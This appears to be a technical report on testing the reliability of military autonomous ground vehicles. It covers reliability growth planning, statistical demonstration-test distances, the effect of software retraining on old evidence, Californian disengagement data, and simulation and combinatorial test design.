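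The reliability goal for the end of developmental testing has to be higher than the requirement. In an official example that the National Research Council reproduces, the requirement is 65 hours between operational mission failures and the goal is 90. The planners expect reliability to drop by 10 per cent when soldiers take over and expose new faults, which leaves 81 hours. The margin above 65 hours makes it more likely that a limited operational test will confirm the requirement. With the same proportions, a 2,400-mile requirement would call for a goal of about 3,300 miles.

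### How often programmes meet their requirements

For several years DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, published counts of how many programmes with a reliability requirement met it in major operational tests. Its *FY 2015 Annual Report* gives 18 of 34 for fiscal 2014 and 9 of 24 for fiscal 2015. A year later, DOT&E counted 11 of 26.

The last two figures understate the success rate because they count systems that could not be judged as not meeting a requirement. In fiscal 2016, four of the 26 systems failed their requirement, four met it only in part, and seven had too little test data or no reliability requirement. Without the systems that could not be judged, the success rates are 9 of 18 for fiscal 2015 and 11 of 19 for fiscal 2016, so about half of the programmes succeeded in each of the three years. In fiscal 2015, DOT&E also judged four more systems reliable enough for their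 missions, although they had missed their requirement or never had one.

The newest figures are for operational suitability, which covers reliability but also matters such as availability, safety and training. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), 3 of the 13 systems assessed were suitable, compared with 77 of 159 (48 per cent) over the previous nine years. The report attributes the shortfalls in the other ten to hardware and software reliability and availability, safety problems and training. With only 13 systems, three or fewer would be suitable by chance about 6 per cent of the time even if the earlier rate still applied. The figures therefore don't prove a decline, but they give no sign of improvement.

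These counts cover aircraft, ships, radios and missiles as well as vehicles, so they don't predict how any one truck will perform, but they are a reasonable starting point for judging the promises made about a new programme. Self-driving vehicles have the usual mechanical and electronic faults plus a large body of new software, so they probably won't do better than average.

### Why growth plans fail

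Many programmes start with reliability that is too low. The National Research Council describes first developmental tests that produced more failures than the plan had allowed for the entire programme, and calls this all too common in recent defence testing. Hard work later may not be enough to fix the problem, because the growth ceiling limits how far reliability can improve.

Older policy may have encouraged the problem. The National Research Council notes that a military standard the Pentagon cancelled in 1998 assumed that about 30 per cent of a system's reliability would come from design and 70 per cent from growth during testing. Critics thought this too reactive because it encouraged programmes to build unreliable systems and count on fixing them during testing.

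The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle programme comes closest to a controlled comparison. All three competing companies ran a growth programme with extensive testing, but only one met the reliability goals. DOT&E concluded from the difference that companies should base their first reliability estimates on realistic tests, scored by the agreed rules, and that the government should approve those rules early. It also concluded that programmes should fix minor faults, which can build up until they stop a mission, and should leave enough time and money for the work.

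Some reliability requirements are unrealistic from the start. The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle was originally required to average 4,500 miles between operational mission failures, far above the figure for comparable vehicles such as the Humvee. The users' representatives cut this to 2,400 miles after DOT&E and others advised them on what was achievable and what missions needed. Oshkosh's vehicle would still have passed under the original requirement, but a short trial could not have given much confidence in that result.

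Other programmes run out of time or enter operational testing with serious known faults. DOT&E lists both among the common reasons for failure, along with weak contracts and disputes over scoring. More than a quarter of the programmes in its review had operational tests shorter than the reliability figure they were supposed to check. An example would be a 2,000-mile test of a 2,400-mile requirement.

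Programmes may do better when reliability is a key performance parameter, one of the few requirements that the buyer treats as essential. Among the 34 programmes tested in fiscal 2014, seven of the eight that had one for reliability met their reliability requirement, compared with 11 of the 26 that did not. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. But DOT&E calls the evidence limited, which seems right because programmes may give reliability this status mainly when they already expect to meet the requirement.

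Estimates of fix effectiveness are another weak point, because they usually come from expert judgement or records of other systems. In the truck example, raising the estimate from 0.7 to 0.8 lifts the ceiling from 149 miles to 208. A programme that has fallen short can use the same kind of judgement to claim credit for fixes it has not yet tested. The National Research Council warns that projections which include this credit are too high if they ignore faults that testing has not yet exposed, and that they cannot credibly make up a large shortfall. The panel also advises against using growth models to forecast when a system will reach its requirement without thorough validation for that purpose, which it expects would usually show that the models fail beyond the very near future.

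Officials can claim reliability growth that test data don't support, as happened with the US Navy's Remote Multi-Mission Vehicle, an uncrewed craft that travelled partly submerged and towed a mine-hunting sonar. After years of poor reliability, the Pentagon ordered a three-phase growth programme in 2010. In 2013 tests, after the growth programme had ended, the craft averaged 31.3 hours between operational mission failures, against a requirement of 75. Navy officials nevertheless told Congress that it substantially exceeded its requirements, and Pentagon acquisition officials later cited an estimate of 75.3 hours. DOT&E rejected that estimate as inflated and found no statistical evidence of growth across three successive versions. The Navy cancelled the vehicle programme in early 2016. A ground vehicle programme could make the same mistake. A basic safeguard is to check that the confidence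 interval for the growth rate excludes zero before reporting that reliability has grown.

Faults cost least to remove when engineers find them before any vehicle drives. The Army's Center for Reliability Growth, at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, tries to help engineers find faults this early and plan reliability growth. Bond (2025), in *DEVCOM Analysis Center*, describes its tools, which include growth models that defence staff can use free of charge. For artificial intelligence, the centre has produced an interactive "failure mode wheel" showing 31 ways a system can fail. It has also adapted its reliability scorecard to cover the choice of model, the quality of the data and the control of software versions. Its engineers worry that autonomous ground vehicles may treat leaves like trees and change course needlessly, misidentify objects they can only partly see, or follow deceptive road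 markings. Bond gives no results from programmes that have used these tools. The wheel can remind a team what to look for, but PM2 also requires data on how often each fault occurs and how well the fixes work, which only testing can supply. It is also unclear whether growth models suit driving software, because each new version can change how the vehicle behaves everywhere.

### What a test plan must contain

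American programmes set out their testing in a test and evaluation master plan or a shorter equivalent. Under the Department of Defense's manual of December 2024, the plan has to include, among much else:

- measures and methods for judging the reliability, availability and maintainability of both hardware and software;
- the programme's system for reporting, analysing and correcting failures, including its reliability growth strategy;
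- a schedule with enough time between test periods to correct deficiencies, and enough time afterwards to analyse the results;
- the length of each test or the number of runs, with sample sizes and statistical confidence where appropriate;
- the number of test vehicles, when the testers need them, and whether they are prototypes or represent the production model;
- the risks and limitations of the testing, with ways to reduce them and the resources this would take.

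The contract also has to give government testers access to the company's test plans, data and reports, including the data used to train the algorithms if the vehicle is self-driving. Without this access, evaluators could not tell whether the company had already driven the test route hundreds of times.

"Growth strategy" is a vague term, and older guidance gives a more useful account of what one should contain. DOT&E's *Reliability Growth Guidance* calls for an initial reliability estimate and its source, a planning curve, and a justification for the assumed fix effectiveness and management strategy. The Army's 2011 memorandum also put the curve into the development contract, so that it binds the company as well as the programme office. For an autonomous truck, a careful reviewer would probably first ask on what terrain, and with how much human help, the prototype achieved the initial estimate.

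Faster procurement leaves less time to improve reliability. The Pentagon's middle-tier route lets a programme skip much of the usual process to build a prototype or field a nearly finished product quickly. Test plans must still include reliability among the criteria for prototypes. But a programme fielding a product is supposed to begin production within six months of its start. That may be long enough to confirm that a mature vehicle works, but it leaves little time for several rounds of testing and correction.

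These requirements may change, because DOT&E says it will overhaul its testing policy, guidance and manuals to support faster acquisition. It already has less capacity to enforce them. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts in May 2025 that took the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. By February 2026 its oversight list covered 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier programmes. When a programme is not on the list, the official who decides whether it may proceed also approves its test plan.

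## How much test driving is enough when the software keeps changing?

Once engineers stop changing a vehicle, its buyer can run a demonstration test, driving that version far enough to show, with a stated level of confidence, that it meets its requirement. Armies can afford enough miles to test the rate of ordinary breakdowns, but most cannot drive enough to test the rate of serious accidents. If engineers then retrain the driving software, the earlier miles may no longer be valid evidence for either rate.

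### Testing one fixed version

Suppose a vehicle fails independently and at a constant rate, once every $M$ miles on average. Its chance of driving $T$ miles without a failure is $e^{-T/M}$. Testers choose $T$ so that a vehicle that only just misses the requirement has a small chance of passing. One minus that chance is the confidence, $C$. If the test allows no failures, the distance is

$$T = -\ln(1-C)\,M$$

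Showing that the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle meets its requirement of 2,400 miles between operational mission failures would take about 3,860 test miles without a failure for 80 per cent confidence, and 7,190 for 95 per cent. Ten vehicles each driving 100 miles a day would cover the first distance in four days and the second in just over a week. A 2,000-mile test would give only 57 per cent confidence, even if nothing failed.

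At 80 per cent confidence, a vehicle that just misses the requirement still passes the test one time in five. The confidence level is not the chance that a vehicle which has passed meets the requirement. That chance also depends on how likely the vehicle was to meet it before the test, which the formula ignores.

The developer runs a risk too. A vehicle that averages 7,200 miles between failures is three times better than required, yet it has about a 41 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,860 miles, and so of failing the test. Testers can reduce this risk by allowing a few failures and driving further. If they allow up to $k$ failures, the distance is the value of $T$ that satisfies

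$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{(T/M)^i}{i!}\,e^{-T/M} = 1-C$$

The table gives the results for a 2,400-mile requirement at 80 per cent confidence.

| Failures allowed | Test miles needed | Chance that a vehicle averaging 7,200 miles fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,860 | 41% |
| 1 | 7,190 | 26% |
| 2 | 10,270 | 17% |
| 3 | 13,240 | 11% |
| 5 | 18,970 | 5% |

Testers have to choose the test distance and the number of allowed failures before they start. If they extend the test each time the vehicle fails, until the result looks acceptable, a bad vehicle gets several chances to pass.

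A vehicle that only moderately exceeds the reliability requirement is much more likely to pass a long test than a short one. The Army planned 96,000 miles of testing for its production Joint Light Tactical Vehicles, in which up to 34 failures would demonstrate the requirement at 80 per cent confidence. A vehicle averaging 3,600 miles between failures would pass that test about 93 per cent of the time, but would pass the 3,860-mile test only 34 per cent of the time.

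In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) worked out similar plans for cars, using the robotaxi company Waymo's road-test record in California. They assumed that each car drove 210 miles a day and was unacceptable if it disengaged more than once every 13,100 miles, approximately. In all the plans below, a car that passed still had an 8.6 per cent chance of being unacceptable.

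| Vehicle-days of testing | Disengagements allowed | Chance of passing | Chance that a car that failed was good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 687 | 10 | 64% | 18% |
| 965 | 15 | 71% | 14% |
| 1,302 | 21 | 76% | 10% |

The longest plan amounts to about 273,000 miles. These chances also depend on Waymo's earlier record, which is the starting belief about the cars in the calculation. A new military truck has no such record, so its testers could use the method but not these results.

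### Deaths and serious accidents

An army needs about 3 million accident-free miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle has no more than one serious accident per million miles. The ten vehicles in the earlier example would take more than eight years to drive that far.

Researchers knew long before self-driving cars that testing alone can rarely prove a very low failure rate. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to self-driving cars in the widely cited *Driving to Safety* (2016). Zhao, Salako and colleagues summarise its main result in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car was at least as safe, a developer would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. To show that it was 20 per cent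 safer, allowing for some deaths, would take about 5 billion miles.

Waymo reports that its civilian fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, nearly as far as the smaller of these distances. RAND's figure assumes a single unchanging vehicle, while Waymo's miles cover years of software updates, so they aren't a demonstration test in RAND's sense. An army with ten test vehicles, each driving 100 miles a day, would need about 740 years to match Waymo's total.

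Waymo can also learn from events that are more common than deaths. Waymo (2026) reports 93 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists. These are the company's own figures, but the approach is statistically sound because a comparison based on frequent events needs fewer miles. An army could do the same with minor collisions or near misses, but it would have to show that a vehicle with fewer near misses also has fewer serious accidents, which isn't guaranteed.

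### What a retrained model does to old evidence

This arithmetic assumes that soldiers will use the same vehicle that was tested. A mechanic can reroute a cable without changing the rest of the truck, but retraining a neural network changes many of its internal numbers at once. A model retrained to find ditches in grass may therefore respond differently to bushes that it used to handle well.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence is no longer valid once the model changes. They recommend that engineers treat retraining as a repair, record the new version, retest whatever the change affects, and compare failure rates before and after.

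Simply adding the old software's test miles to the new software's would be a mistake, because the total can hide a drop in reliability. Suppose version A of a truck's software drives 7,190 miles without a failure, which demonstrates the required average of 2,400 miles between failures at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers then retrain it, and the new version, B, fails every 600 miles on average. B still has a 43 per cent chance of completing its first 500 miles without a failure. If it does, the combined record of 7,690 miles with no failures looks better than A's alone. But B's own 500 miles support an average of only 311 miles between failures, even at 80 per cent confidence.

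Starting again with each version is safer, but whether it is practical depends on what the programme wants to show. If a new version came out every week, the ten test vehicles would together drive about 7,000 miles on each. Without any failures, that would demonstrate the 2,400-mile requirement with almost 95 per cent confidence. But even trucks averaging 7,200 miles between failures would complete a week without one only 38 per cent of the time, so a weekly test should allow some failures and accept lower confidence. For a limit of one serious accident per million miles, 7,000 accident-free miles would give only 0.7 per cent confidence. An army releasing software weekly could not show by driving alone that each version met that limit.

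Some test evidence remains valid after an update. Retraining doesn't alter the axles, so testers can keep the old record of hardware failures and repeat only the driving part of the test. However, the software then has to meet a stricter target of its own, such as the 6,500 miles between non-hardware failures implied by the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle's two requirements. To show that at 80 per cent confidence, every version must drive about 10,500 miles without a software failure. New software may also brake harder or drive faster over rough ground, which would wear the chassis differently.

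### Carrying some evidence forward

Conservative Bayesian inference gives partial credit to earlier evidence. In the approach Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor states only the probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$, which is stricter than the rate $p$ that the test has to demonstrate. Of all the starting distributions for the failure rate that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to choose a full starting distribution and update it with the test results. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on this choice, which assessors often make for mathematical convenience.

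If there are no failures, the least favourable case is easy to describe. With probability $\theta$ the vehicle only just meets its goal, and otherwise it only just misses the requirement. For small failure rates, the miles needed to reach confidence $C$ are then approximately

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

In this method, $C$ is the probability that the vehicle meets the requirement, given the stated belief and the test. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that its developer aims to make 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent sure that it is at least as safe as a human. An assessor who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million miles, and RAND's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

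The same formula works for a truck with a requirement of 2,400 miles between failures, an engineering goal of 7,200 miles and a desired confidence of 80 per cent. An assessor who is 70 per cent sure beforehand that the truck meets the goal needs 1,940 miles without a failure, about half the distance in the standard test. At 50 per cent the distance rises to 4,990 miles, and at 30 per cent to 8,040 miles. Only about half of the American programmes that DOT&E could judge in fiscal 2014 to 2016 met their reliability requirements, so an assessor would need unusually good reasons to be 70 per cent sure that a new self-driving truck is three times as reliable as required. For most programmes, using this method honestly would probably lengthen the test.

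Zhao and colleagues suggest that such reasons could come from a simpler safety system that can stop the vehicle. Engineers can verify this system by conventional means because it doesn't rely on machine learning. It helps more with collisions than with breakdowns, since a truck that stops safely in the wrong place has still failed its mission.

Zhao and colleagues' method cannot support a claim better than the engineering goal, however much failure-free driving a car completes, because the assessor has stated no belief about anything better. Once failures occur, it can also require far more driving than the classical calculation. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion. The least favourable possibility is then that a car which meets its goal would be almost perfect. Since 43 deaths would be nearly impossible with such a car, the evidence would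 point to an unsafe one. Military vehicles fail fairly often, so the method suits rare accidents better than breakdowns.

To deal with a new version, the assessor adds one more judgement, the probability $\varphi$ that version B fails no more often than version A. If A has driven $n_A$ miles and B has driven $n_B$, all without failure, the confidence that B meets the requirement is approximately

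$$\frac{(\theta+\varphi-1)\,e^{-\epsilon(n_A+n_B)}}{(\theta+\varphi-1)\,e^{-\epsilon(n_A+n_B)}+(1-\theta)\,e^{-p(n_A+n_B)}+(1-\varphi)\,e^{-p\,n_B}}$$

The numerator, which is also the first term in the denominator, represents the case where both versions meet the goal. The $(1-\theta)$ term represents the case where both just miss the requirement, and every mile driven by either version makes that less likely. The $(1-\varphi)$ term represents the case where A was almost perfect and the update made the software worse. Only B's miles make this case less likely, because A would be expected to have a perfect record in it anyway. If $\theta+\varphi$ is 1 or less, the method gives no confidence in B, however far either version has driven.

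In the car example, A has driven its 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the updated version, B, is no worse, B needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99 per cent certain, B needs about 19 million miles. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as far as A drove, because the assessor's strong initial belief was about A and only part of it applies to B.

For the truck, suppose version A has driven the 1,940 miles it needed with a prior belief of 70 per cent. Version B then needs a further 310 miles if the assessor is 99 per cent sure that it is no worse than A, 2,570 miles if 90 per cent sure and 4,500 miles if 80 per cent sure. In the last case, the standard 3,860-mile test would be shorter and would require no beliefs about the update.

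Almost everything therefore depends on justifying a high value of $\varphi$. As evidence, Zhao and colleagues mention simulator tests before release and libraries of regression tests, which repeat old situations to check that the new software still handles them. A developer could also point to its history of updates. But to show from that history alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 99 per cent of its updates do no harm, it would need about 300 harmless updates in a row, with enough driving on each to establish that it was harmless.

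### What Californian road tests show about growth

Another way to handle changing software is to fit a growth curve to all the versions, as Duane's rule and the Crow-AMSAA model do for hardware. The best public data for trying this comes from California, where companies testing self-driving vehicles must report their disengagements and mileage.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied eight growth models, including Duane's, to 51 months of Waymo's reports, which covered 528 disengagements. After each disengagement, they used every model to forecast how far the cars would drive before the next one, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Most models consistently forecast distances that were too long or too short. Correcting each model for its past errors, which the researchers call recalibration,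 removed most of the bias in most of them. Four corrected models then gave roughly the same forecast, that the cars had an even chance of driving 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement.

This study is the strongest evidence that growth models can forecast anything useful about driving software, but it tested only very short forecasts, each reaching no further than the next disengagement. It didn't test whether a model could predict, a year in advance, when the cars would reach a target, which is what a military programme office would most like to know. For much of the period the companies had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month and checked whether this affected the results.

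From December 2017, the reports give the date of each disengagement. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) analysed the first two years of these dated records for Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. The companies' 482 cars drove about 4.3 million miles and disengaged 479 times. The researchers compared three standard growth formulas (Gompertz, Musa-Okumoto and Weibull) with a flexible curve that can take almost any rising shape, and concluded that reliability had improved overall.

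Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 events in 2026. They fitted a constant monthly percentage change to each company's disengagements per mile, and widened the margins of error where the monthly counts varied more than chance would explain. The table shows their monthly changes beside the start and end rates from Hong and colleagues' best-fitting formulas.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end | Monthly change in rate | Clear trend in the reanalysis? |
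|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.71 million | 224 | about 0.1 to 0.05 | −2.1% | No |
| Cruise | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.2 to about 0.05 | −7.0% | Improving |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 10 to about 0.1 | −13.6% | Improving |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | flat at about 0.6 | +0.8% | No |

The two studies agree about Cruise and Zoox but differ on Waymo, which had driven the furthest. In the 2021 analysis, Waymo's disengagement rate roughly halved. In the reanalysis, the 95 per cent interval for the change over the whole two years runs from about a 70 per cent fall to a 27 per cent rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring and not reported progress. That seems right for this period, because 224 disengagements over 2.7 million miles were too few, and too unevenly spread, to show whether Waymo's cars were improving.

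Pony AI's disengagement rate improved in both studies, but probably by less than it appears. Hong and colleagues note that all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. The improvement is therefore measured from a starting rate of 10 per 1,000 miles for those two cars to a later rate for a fleet.

The choice of formula matters even more for forecasts. For Waymo, the Gompertz and Musa-Okumoto formulas fitted the past almost equally well, with scores of 2,769.70 and 2,769.78 on a standard measure of fit. But in the Gompertz formula the total number of disengagements approaches a ceiling, so the cars eventually stop disengaging, while in the Musa-Okumoto formula the total keeps rising without limit, at a slowing pace. If the fitted Gompertz curve continued for another year, Waymo's rate would halve again, from about 0.056 to 0.027 disengagements per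 1,000 miles, but two years of data gave no good reason to prefer that forecast.

Both studies also lack an important detail, because the Californian reports give the car, date, place and stated cause of each disengagement but not the software version. Analysts can see that a company's disengagement rate fell over a year, but they cannot tell whether 12 updates each helped a little or one helped a lot and another did harm. Pan and colleagues want developers to record the version with every failure. Their data came from a public repository that Zheng, Clark and colleagues set up because companies usually keep reliability data private (*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, 2025).

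Zheng and colleagues extended the use of growth curves in their 2023 test plans. For a fleet that was still improving, one plan had five cars drive 200 miles a day for 157 days and allowed up to 11 disengagements. A pass would support a claim about the average disengagement rate over two years, starting when the test began. Almost four-fifths of that period comes after the test ends, so the claim depends on improvements that engineers have not yet made. It assumes that a Weibull curve fitted to Waymo's past data will continue to hold. A buyer of military vehicles shouldn't accept that assumption in an acceptance test.

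In both of their papers, Zhao and colleagues reject growth curves as evidence of safety. A rising trend doesn't show that the latest update is an improvement. If that update makes the software much worse, the curve will not change until the next failure. They add that when the software improves and safety drivers rarely have to intervene, the drivers pay less attention and trust the car more, so they may miss dangers they would once have caught. The disengagement rate would then fall both because the software had improved and because drivers were missing dangers.

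### The Pentagon's growth curves

In its 2025 guidebook, the US Department of Defense nevertheless recommends growth curves for autonomous vehicles. It advises testers to choose their measures early, plot them over time as they would for hardware reliability, and use statistics to judge the trend. It suggests that the curves can show when a system is falling behind and needs more work, help estimate when it will be good enough, and support key programme decisions.

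The department warns that testers may choose a model that doesn't suit the data, estimate its parameters badly or ignore its assumptions. It also warns that simple models may not suit complex systems, and that most take no account of changes in the environment. The Californian studies give examples of nearly all of these problems. Waymo's data were not enough to distinguish between formulas that made different predictions, Pony AI's starting rate was based on two cars, and Pan and colleagues found far more variation than a simple model assumes.

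The warnings undermine one of the recommended uses of the curve, which is estimating when a vehicle will be good enough. That estimate requires extending the curve to software versions that don't exist yet and often to terrain that the vehicle hasn't driven. The curve is still good for showing that progress has stalled, because that requires only comparing recent results with earlier ones. The guidebook gives no worked example and no minimum number of failures, so a programme office could draw a curve through five points and still comply with it.

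A curve would be more useful if testers kept the routes, speeds and takeover rules the same from one version to the next and plotted each type of terrain separately. They would also need some unfamiliar routes, because engineers can tune software to a course they know. These curves could guide development, but for acceptance the army would still need a demonstration test of the version it intended to issue.

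### Do the road data carry over to off-road driving?

An army can learn almost nothing about its own vehicles from the Californian failure rates. By late 2019, Waymo and Cruise vehicles were disengaging about once every 20,000 miles on public roads. The off-road system that Han and colleagues cite needed help about every 400 metres. The two measures are not comparable, and even if they were, nobody could use one to predict the other.

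The methods carry over better, and some are easier to use when failures are frequent. An off-road vehicle that needs help once a mile would produce 479 interventions in 479 miles, as many events as four companies recorded in 4.3 million miles. A programme could therefore estimate a growth rate with a few vehicles in a few weeks. As the vehicle improved, interventions would become rarer and the estimates would need more driving, as they do on the road.

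Uneven conditions are a bigger problem. In the reanalysis, Pony AI's monthly counts varied about three times as much as a constant underlying trend would produce, and Waymo's about twice as much. If off-road results are three times as variable as the simple formulas assume, a programme needs about three times as many miles to measure a trend equally well. The factor could easily be higher off road, since rain can turn a firm track into mud overnight. No published study appears to measure this factor or to fit growth models to off-road military driving.

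Zhao and colleagues' method for new versions also applies to new places, with cities A and B in place of versions A and B. For an army, A might be a gravel road and B a forest. The assessor must then state how likely it is that the truck fails no more often in the forest than on gravel. For most trucks that probability is close to zero, so the gravel miles would not help show that the truck is reliable in the forest. Forest miles could support a claim about gravel, which is a reason to test on difficult ground early. But which ground is more difficult depends on the vehicle's weaknesses. A truck that copes with forest may still be blinded by the dust that a convoy raises on a dry road.

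The formulas also count each mile as new evidence, which is a rough approximation on public roads and often a bad one on a test range. A truck could complete the 3,860-mile test by driving 386 laps of a ten-mile course. If nothing failed, the army would have good evidence about the engine and the tyres, but it would mostly have learned that the driving software can handle that one course.

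## What can simulation and proving-ground tests show?

In a simulator or on a proving ground, unlike on an ordinary drive, testers choose what the vehicle encounters. They can put the same ditch in front of every software version, then make it narrower, darker or more overgrown. These tests are good for finding faults and comparing versions. They are much weaker evidence of how often a vehicle will fail in service, because testers also leave out some conditions, often without noticing.

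### From recorded data to an empty vehicle

The cheapest test is replay, in which engineers feed recorded sensor data to new software and see what it would have done. *VCTP* (2026), which describes a route planner for off-road vehicles, reports a replay test on 27 field recordings. The recordings capture real grass and dust, but they do not change in response to the software's decisions. If the new software would have turned left where the old software turned right, the data still show the view to the right, and the rest of the replay is of little use.

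In a simulator, each steering command changes the vehicle's position and therefore what its sensors detect next. Engineers usually test the driving software alone first (software in the loop), then add the vehicle's real computer or other physical parts (hardware in the loop). Testing with the real computer can reveal delays that a fast desktop machine would hide. It can reveal overheating, which caused navigation failures on the small Texas truck, only if engineers heat the computer during the test.

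In the next stage, called vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle drives across an empty yard while its software receives simulated sensor data. Testers can also insert virtual objects into real camera and lidar data, so that a real truck brakes for a simulated pedestrian. Military testers extend this to whole units in "live, virtual and constructive" tests. Live elements are real, virtual ones are simulated systems with real people at the controls, and constructive ones simulate the people too. For example, one real truck could follow a simulated convoy while a real soldier supervises. The Department of Defense advises programmes to start with mostly constructive elements and add virtual and live ones as the system matures.

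*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports matching tests at several of these stages, using a model car on indoor tracks. Some failures did not carry over from one stage to another. Differences in what the sensors detected mattered more than differences in how the car moved, and tests that added virtual objects to real sensor data came closest to fully real driving. The finding about movement may not hold off road, because an indoor floor gives the wheels steady grip and the experiment could hardly have exposed the errors that mud would cause.

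The vehicle then drives itself around a closed course with a safety operator aboard. A proving ground has ditches of known width, measured slopes and known soils, so testers can compare what the software detected with what was there. Before they take the operator out, they need to show that the remote stop works everywhere on the course, including behind hills. Delay in the stop command also lengthens the stopping distance. At 10 m/s, an extra half second increases it from 12.3 m to 17.3 m. In the first runs without an operator, testers also discover how much the operator had been doing unnoticed, such as wiping mud off a lens or smelling hot brakes.

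### Choosing the test cases

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in input can change the output, and there are too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to choose which ones to use.

When there are only a few conditions, testers can still run every combination. In *Off-Road Autonomy Validation Using Scalable Digital Twin Simulations Within High-Performance Computing Clusters*, Samak, Samak and colleagues (2024) had a simulated Polaris buggy brake for a moose on a dirt road. Eight kinds of weather, four times of day and four object detectors made 128 cases. Running 16 at a time took 1.3 hours instead of more than ten. The buggy passed 58 cases. One clear pattern was that, with the two smallest detectors,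 it failed all 32 cases set at midnight or 6 a.m. Nobody had trained these detectors for off-road scenes, so the scores are weak evidence of how a serious military system would perform.

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Five conditions at three levels each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and ten conditions make 59,049. Combinatorial testing instead covers every *pair* of settings. Five conditions form ten pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, so there are 90 pairs of settings. A single run covers ten of them, and 11 carefully chosen runs cover all 90. Here is one such set for the ditch in the meadow.

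| Run | Speed | Grass | Light | Ground | Ditch width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 m/s | short | day | dry | 0.5 m |
| 2 | 3 m/s | knee-high | dusk | muddy | 1 m |
| 3 | 6 m/s | short | dusk | damp | 2 m |
| 4 | 10 m/s | knee-high | day | damp | 1 m |
| 5 | 6 m/s | waist-high | dusk | dry | 1 m |
| 6 | 6 m/s | knee-high | night | damp | 0.5 m |
| 7 | 3 m/s | waist-high | night | damp | 2 m |
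| 8 | 10 m/s | short | night | muddy | 1 m |
| 9 | 6 m/s | waist-high | day | muddy | 2 m |
| 10 | 10 m/s | knee-high | night | dry | 2 m |
| 11 | 10 m/s | waist-high | dusk | muddy | 0.5 m |

The vehicle drives through waist-high grass at 10 m/s in run 11, through waist-high grass at night in run 7, and at 10 m/s at night in runs 8 and 10. No run combines all three conditions, although that is probably the most dangerous situation on the list. Covering every combination of three settings takes about 33 runs. Even then, most combinations occur only once, and if the vehicle fails to detect a ditch one time in five, there is an 80 per cent chance that a single run will not reveal the problem.

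A designed experiment instead aims to measure how much each condition matters. In a balanced set of 27 runs, every pair of settings appears exactly three times. Testers can then compare nine night runs with nine day runs that have the same mix of speeds, grass heights and other conditions. US defence regulations require this kind of statistical planning. The Department of Defense also recommends testing in rounds, so that each round builds on the results of the last.

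If speed affects detection, testers next need to find the speed at which detection starts to fail. Suppose the software detects the ditch at 3 m/s and misses it at 10 m/s. Testers can try the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six runs locate the boundary to within about 0.1 m/s, whereas testing the whole range in 0.1 m/s steps would take about 70. Automated tools search for such boundaries across many conditions at once by looking for places where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. Live tests should start with those places, because a small error in the simulator could move the boundary.

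Some search programs use each result to choose what to try next. *Adversarial Scene Generation for Virtual Validation of Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles* (Sender, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2022) describes one that arranged trees and bushes to make a simulated military buggy take a needlessly long route. To give the program a flaw to exploit, the researchers had trained the buggy's vision software on only one kind of bush, and the software mistook tree shadows for obstacles. In the smallest experiment, with eight plants, the program tried about 5,000 scenes and found 682 that the team thought worth a developer's attention. In many of these, the buggy drove in a loop or went round almost every plant.

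The team didn't compare the search with random planting, so it is unclear how much the learning helped. The buggy also often behaved very differently when they reran a scene, and they could not explain why. This is a serious problem for any boundary search, because the midpoint method works only if the same conditions give the same result. It also means that one clean rerun does not prove that a fix has worked.

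Testers also cause faults on purpose, a practice the Department of Defense calls failure path testing. They send invalid data, cut a network connection or overload the processor, then check whether the software reports the fault and responds in a controlled way. For example, if the lidar image freezes for half a second at 10 m/s, the vehicle drives five metres on old data. A sensible response would be to slow down until new data arrive, or to let a separate safety monitor take over. Once engineers have built such a test, they can repeat it on every new software version with almost no extra work.

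Formal verification goes further than any set of test cases by proving mathematically that a design obeys a rule in every state it can reach, for example that a stop command always overrides a drive command. The method suits small, well-defined pieces of software but becomes very expensive for large systems. The department also warns that it may not suit complex interactions with the physical world, which include most off-road driving.

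### What an off-road simulator has to get right

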